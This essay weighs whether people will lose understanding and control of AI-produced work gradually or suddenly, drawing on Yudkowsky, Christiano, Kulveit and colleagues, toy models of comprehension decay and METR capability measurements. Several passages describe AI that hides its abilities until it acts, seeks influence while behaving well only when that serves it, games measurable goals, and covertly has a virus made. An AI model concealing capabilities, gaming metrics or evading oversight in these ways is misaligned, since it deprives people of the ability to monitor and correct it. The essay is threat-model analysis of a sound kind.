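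Yudkowsky took up Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and asked how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He has often pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for things like making hand axes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brains also enabled people to do chemistry and go to the moon. If AI crossed a similar threshold, it might become superhuman in several new areas at once and, in each of them, use facts that people don't know. Specialists could perhaps catch up in one area in ten years, but they would have to catch up in all of them together. An AI that expected people to interfere would also have a reason to hide what it could do, so people might notice nothing until it acted.

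Human evolution is a mixed precedent for a sudden loss of comprehension. Our species is around 300,000 years old but has been able to reach the moon for less than 60 years. The potential to do chemistry may have arrived fairly suddenly, but people needed a very long time to use it. AI systems would probably use new abilities sooner, because they start with everything people have written down and can share what they learn by copying it. They would still have to run experiments, some of which are slow.

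### The case for a gradual loss

In June 2000 the journal Nature published a very short story by Ted Chiang, *Catching Crumbs from the Table*. In it, some parents have had their children's brains enhanced before birth. These "metahumans" share their discoveries directly from brain to brain, in a form that ordinary people cannot receive. The narrator writes for a scientific journal that has received no original research in 25 years. Some human scientists have given up, and others now interpret the metahumans' work by translating papers, taking apart devices to learn the principles behind them, and studying experiments from a distance.

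Chiang's scientists first stop making original discoveries, and then lose direct access to what others have discovered. Everyone knows this has happened, and nobody is in danger. The metahumans don't put much effort into explaining themselves. The mathematicians who studied the Riemann proof were in an importantly different situation, because Claude helped write several of their explanations.

Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a gradual loss. He argues that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, but the goals they care about are often hard to measure. For instance, a police force can use AI to reduce reported crimes, which is not the same as reducing crime. At first, reducing one also reduces the other. As AI gets better at improving the numbers, it finds more ways to do so that don't help the real goal, and fewer people can tell the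 difference. In Christiano's account, people still believe they control outcomes after they have lost that control. Some would notice, but informed people would sincerely disagree about whether things were going well, especially as many would be getting richer.

The scenario in the second half of Christiano's post ends much more abruptly. Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that serves them. Then a war or some other crisis causes a few automated systems to fail, and the failures spread through others that depend on them. By that stage society relies on systems that nobody understands well enough to repair or replace. So gradually losing comprehension of these systems could lead people to lose control of them suddenly.

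*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. The economy, culture and governments mostly serve people today because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over this work, governments and companies lose a major reason to keep people satisfied. The paper compares this to states that live off oil revenue and can largely ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

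People would first lose their income from work, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces. They would lose comprehension later. Markets might become too fast and complicated for people to make informed decisions. AI systems might write laws that suit other AI systems, so citizens would need an AI's help to understand the rules they live under. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looked rich.

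Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice in time, because output and public services might improve for years. In their simple model, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. Even people who noticed might fail to stop it. They could ask the government to redistribute the profits, for example, but citizens who depend on the government for their income have less power over it.

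*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is valid, because millions of people who lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI long before they stopped understanding the law.

People can also keep some control over things they don't comprehend. Most citizens have never read their country's tax code and could not follow it, but they hire accountants and can vote out the politicians who wrote it. The danger of losing that control would be greater if every accountant were an AI, because voters would have no human expert to ask whether the law was treating them fairly.

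### What share would people understand?

A simple model shows how a gradual loss could work. The rates in it are only illustrative. Suppose the amount of work AI produces doubles every 6 months, and the amount people digest, by turning it into explanations they can follow, doubles every 24 months. Suppose also that people understand everything at the start. After *t* months, the share they understand is

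2^(*t*/24) / 2^(*t*/6) = 2^(−*t*/8).

The share halves every 8 months, so after two years it is one eighth.

In this model, people get no worse at understanding things, and after two years they understand twice as much as they did at the start. A scientist who read more good explanations every year might feel that things were going well, and would see the problem only by comparing those explanations with everything AI had produced.

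The share digested would never fall if AI also made digestion double every 6 months. AI can speed up digestion. For example, it helped mathematicians turn 17 million lines of Lean into a 700-page paper within two weeks. But it speeds up writing explanations more than reading them. Suppose a result takes ten weeks to digest, with nine spent writing a good explanation and one spent studying it. An AI that wrote the explanation instantly would make digestion ten times faster, but only once. If AI's output kept doubling every 6 months and digestion went back to doubling every 24, the share would fall back to its level before the speedup after about 27 months. To keep up for longer, more people would have to study the results, or the explanations would have to keep getting shorter.

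The model also gives every output equal weight, which is too pessimistic. If only one output in eight is important enough to explain, people could explain all of the important ones for the first two years. They would probably need an AI's help to identify those outputs, though.

### How a smooth curve becomes a jump

Good and Vinge would object that the output in this model doubles at a constant rate, when better AI should also speed up AI research. Suppose the first doubling still takes 6 months, but each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.84 months and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit into

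6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

In practice something would run out first, such as chips or electricity. The table shows the share of AI output people would understand in each case, if the amount they can digest still doubles every 24 months.

| Months | Output doubles at a constant rate | Each doubling takes 80% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 59% | 59% |
| 12 | 35% | 29% |
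| 18 | 21% | 10% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

After a year, the two cases would be hard to tell apart with any realistic measurement. After two years, people in the second case would understand only about a tenth as much of AI's work as people in the first.

Whether the doublings keep getting shorter depends on how strongly each improvement in AI leads to the next. Yudkowsky has compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out as long as each split nucleus caused, on average, slightly less than one further split. The physicists then made a small change that raised the average past one, to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes.

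In November 2026, METR, an organization that tests leading AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that at some point in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI systems as researchers than with only the best human researchers. Cotra warns in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

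The uncertain step is the one from "twice as fast" to "faster and faster". *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three parts: better AI has to provide more research labor, more labor has to lead to more effective research, and more effective research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the METR report shows that the increase in labor is much larger than he had realized. But limited computing power for experiments could still hold research back later, so he considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable". Outsiders cannot investigate this much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

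People's comprehension could also drop suddenly while AI improved steadily, because new results build on old ones. Suppose each new result depends on ten earlier ones, and people understand each of those with the same probability, independently. If they understand 95% of earlier results, they can understand all ten for about 60% of new results. At 80% this falls to 11%, and at 50% to 0.1%. Almost nobody could fully explain the latest work in a field that had explained half of its results, even though the field might seem to be in reasonable shape.

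Companies can cause a sudden drop in comprehension by changing a rule, even if their AI stays the same. For example, a company might require a person to read every change to its software before release, while competitors without this rule release new versions ten times as often. If the company abandons the rule, the share of its new code that somebody has read would fall from 100% to almost nothing overnight. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure of this kind, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage.

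Staff turnover can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If only two people understand a power grid's control system and both retire in the same year, the grid will keep running, so the loss of understanding may go unnoticed until the grid fails. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over. There might then be nobody to replace those two, even before AI can do their jobs.

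### What forecasters missed

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived much earlier than almost anyone had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it said 0.05% and called any answer above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If that chance held for every such window, the average wait would be about 219 years.

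Experts' predictions were no better. Zador recalls that Terence Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and predicted that people and AI together might advance further around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

These errors are good evidence that AI's abilities can surprise even people who follow them closely, but weaker evidence that the abilities themselves improved suddenly. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI published on October 6 and ends with the generalized hypothesis on November 16. The proof therefore came at the end of a series of advances, most of which the public could not see.

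Forecasters can also overreact. In the week after the announcement, a real-money market's implied chance that someone would settle the P versus NP question before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low and has no strong opinion on the new number. He thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high.

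METR's regular measurements show a smoother trend. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the doubling time from 2019 through 2025 was a little over six months. Progress has therefore sped up considerably, but we can't infer from one change of pace whether it will keep speeding up.

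The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less reliable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, so an error of that size would put the true figure as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

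### Why society may change more slowly

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do much worse on tasks without such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

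*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with the way companies use AI. An extrapolation from METR's data suggests that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one Google measured (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough. Some office work may be impossible for anyone to complete as requested, which would make the models look worse than they are. But that alone can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

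Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years.

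If they are right, people will have longer to understand some outputs than the time horizons suggest. During an eight-year drug trial, biologists have time to find out how the drug works. Software has no comparable delay, as Jarred Sumner's 11-day rewrite of Bun shows. People may therefore stop understanding AI's work in software years before they stop understanding its work in medicine, so a single date for the loss of comprehension would not mean much.

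Kapoor and colleagues also want to make drug testing faster, for instance by simulating more of it on computers. That would save lives, but it would leave biologists less time to figure out why a drug works before millions of people take it.

Yudkowsky would probably reply that these delays restrain only an AI that asks for permission. A regulator can hold up a drug for years, but not a virus that an AI has had someone make in secret. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect an all-powerful superintelligence consider such bottlenecks irrelevant, but think those people are ignoring real obstacles. So far the evidence on ordinary work favors Kapoor and colleagues, but we can't infer much from it about an AI that deliberately avoids the usual channels.

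### Signs to watch

A useful sign is the time between a result and an explanation that people can follow. This time would grow steadily if the loss were gradual, while in a sudden loss specialists might make no progress at all on a whole group of new results, perhaps in several fields at once. If the time stayed the same or fell as results became harder, people would be keeping up. The first full written version of the Riemann proof took less than two weeks, but specialists will need longer to explain why it works, so it would be worth recording the dates of both the written proof and the explanation.

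It is easy to underestimate how long people take to explain AI results by counting only the results they have explained. Suppose AI produces ten important results, and people explain five within a month but never explain the rest. The average for the explained results is less than a month. An accurate record would also need to include the unexplained results and how long each has gone without an explanation.

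METR's doubling time indicates whether the growth rate is increasing. The steady model fits better if the doubling time stays near 3.6 months for the next two years, and the accelerating model fits better if it falls to three months and then to two. Small changes are within the margin of error, so it would take several measurements in the same direction to show a trend, and by then there might be little time left to use the information.

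Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence directly, by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. These measures could reveal a gradual loss of control while wages and output were still rising. They would not help much if an AI were hiding what it did.

The most direct measure is the share of AI's work in use that nobody can explain. A software company could pick 100 recent changes at random and ask the people responsible for each one to explain, without AI tools, why it works and predict what would break without it. If they succeeded with 60, the share of all recent changes that people could explain would probably be between 50% and 70%. If that share fell at the rate in the steady model, they would succeed with about 21 in the same test a year later.
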